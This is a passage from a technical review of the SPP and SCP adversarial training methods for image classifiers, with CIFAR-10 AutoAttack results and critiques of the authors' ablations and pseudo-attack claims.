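A classifier cannot avoid this penalty by saturating, because an eigenvalue near zero also misses the target. With s = 1, the penalty in the logistic example is 0.65 at c = 1 and 0.99 at c = 10.

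The value of s also sets a robustness target. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities, the nearest tie between them lies at Fisher-Rao distance

2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂)/√2).

Dividing this by s gives a radius within which the label cannot change, as long as λ stays at or below s² everywhere within it. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and s = 1, the radius is 0.32, and for a nearly certain prediction it approaches 1.57. A penalty applied only at the training images does not guarantee this, because λ may rise between an image and the boundary.

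The condition also cannot hold everywhere. With two labels, the path from equal probabilities to complete certainty has length π/2, so a classifier with s = 1 would reach certainty at distance 1.57 from the boundary, and its eigenvalue would have to fall to zero beyond that. Enforcing the target on inputs far from any boundary would conflict with classifying them confidently, so s has to suit the distances in the data.

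### SPP and SCP

Wei and colleagues use the divergence and the eigenvector v only to choose perturbations. In both methods, they then train the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. SPP (single point perturbation) takes several sign steps on the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence, while SCP (structured confidence perturbation) takes a single step, ε · sign(v).

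The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. AutoAttack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Training method | Unaltered, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87 | 62.37 | 62.49 |
| TRADES | 80.72 | 64.93 | 64.69 |
| SPP | 81.90 | 70.15 | 70.99 |
| SCP | 82.69 | 70.47 | 72.50 |

SCP beat TRADES by 5.5 points on ResNet-18 without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Its margin over more recent methods is smaller. GAWP, the best of the six methods that Wei and colleagues compare, reached 68.89%. They measured all these figures themselves.

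Training and testing used different perturbation budgets. Training used sign steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which are more than three times as long in ℓ2 norm as the test budget allows, but an ℓ2 attack can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255. Robustness under one budget therefore doesn't establish robustness under the other, and Wei and colleagues report no AutoAttack results at ℓ∞ 8/255. The SPP algorithm as printed also lacks a projection step, so its perturbations may exceed the stated budget.

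They credit SPP's result to the combined inner loss, citing an ablation that compares cross-entropy only, KL only, and both. But the first two rows are PGD training and TRADES, with the same figures as in the main table. TRADES also has a different outer loss, so the ablation compares whole training methods. Gowal and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, changing only the inner loss, and found that with the ordinary outer loss, KL did worse than cross-entropy. They did not test the sum of the two inner losses.

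Wei and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL term from 0.1 to 2 and found little change in accuracy, which they interpret as evidence that the two terms complement each other. A simpler reading is that the KL term contributes little. At a weight of 0.1, the search is equivalent to maximising cross-entropy with a label that is 91% the correct answer and 9% the model's own prediction. If this weight works about as well as equal weights, the improvement over PGD training probably comes from another part of the training method.

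Both methods are meant to avoid pseudo-attacks, which raise the loss without changing the top label, but a large KL does not guarantee a new label. This problem particularly affects SCP because its algorithm does not determine the sign of v. If the signs are effectively random, about half of the attacked images in two-label problems would be easier to classify than the originals, at least for small steps.

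Wei and colleagues offer a plot as evidence that pseudo-attacks occur. Many images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method kept a high top probability, while SCP's perturbations lowered it sharply. But the top probability does not show whether the label changed. A successful attack can leave the network highly confident in a wrong answer, and an SCP perturbation can lower confidence without changing the label.

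### How the results compare with the best networks

The closest published comparison for SPP and SCP comes from Gowal and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5).

| Network | Extra images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SCP, ResNet-18 | No | 70.47% |
| SCP, ResNet-50 | No | 72.50% |
| Gowal and colleagues | No | 74.50% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Yes | 80.53% |

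Even the best 2020 result without extra images was higher than SCP's. SCP was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because Gowal and colleagues obtained that result with a far larger network, with 267 million parameters, trained for the ℓ2 budget used in the test. Before their work, the best result without extra images was 69.24%, slightly below SCP's on ResNet-18.

At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best network in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28%. Gowal and colleagues had earlier reached 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them. Their best networks used the TRADES loss, but their separate experiments suggest that other changes mattered at least as much. On the smaller baseline network without extra images, TRADES added 1.1 points, while averaging the weights over training added 1.4. The extra images alone added 7.6 points.
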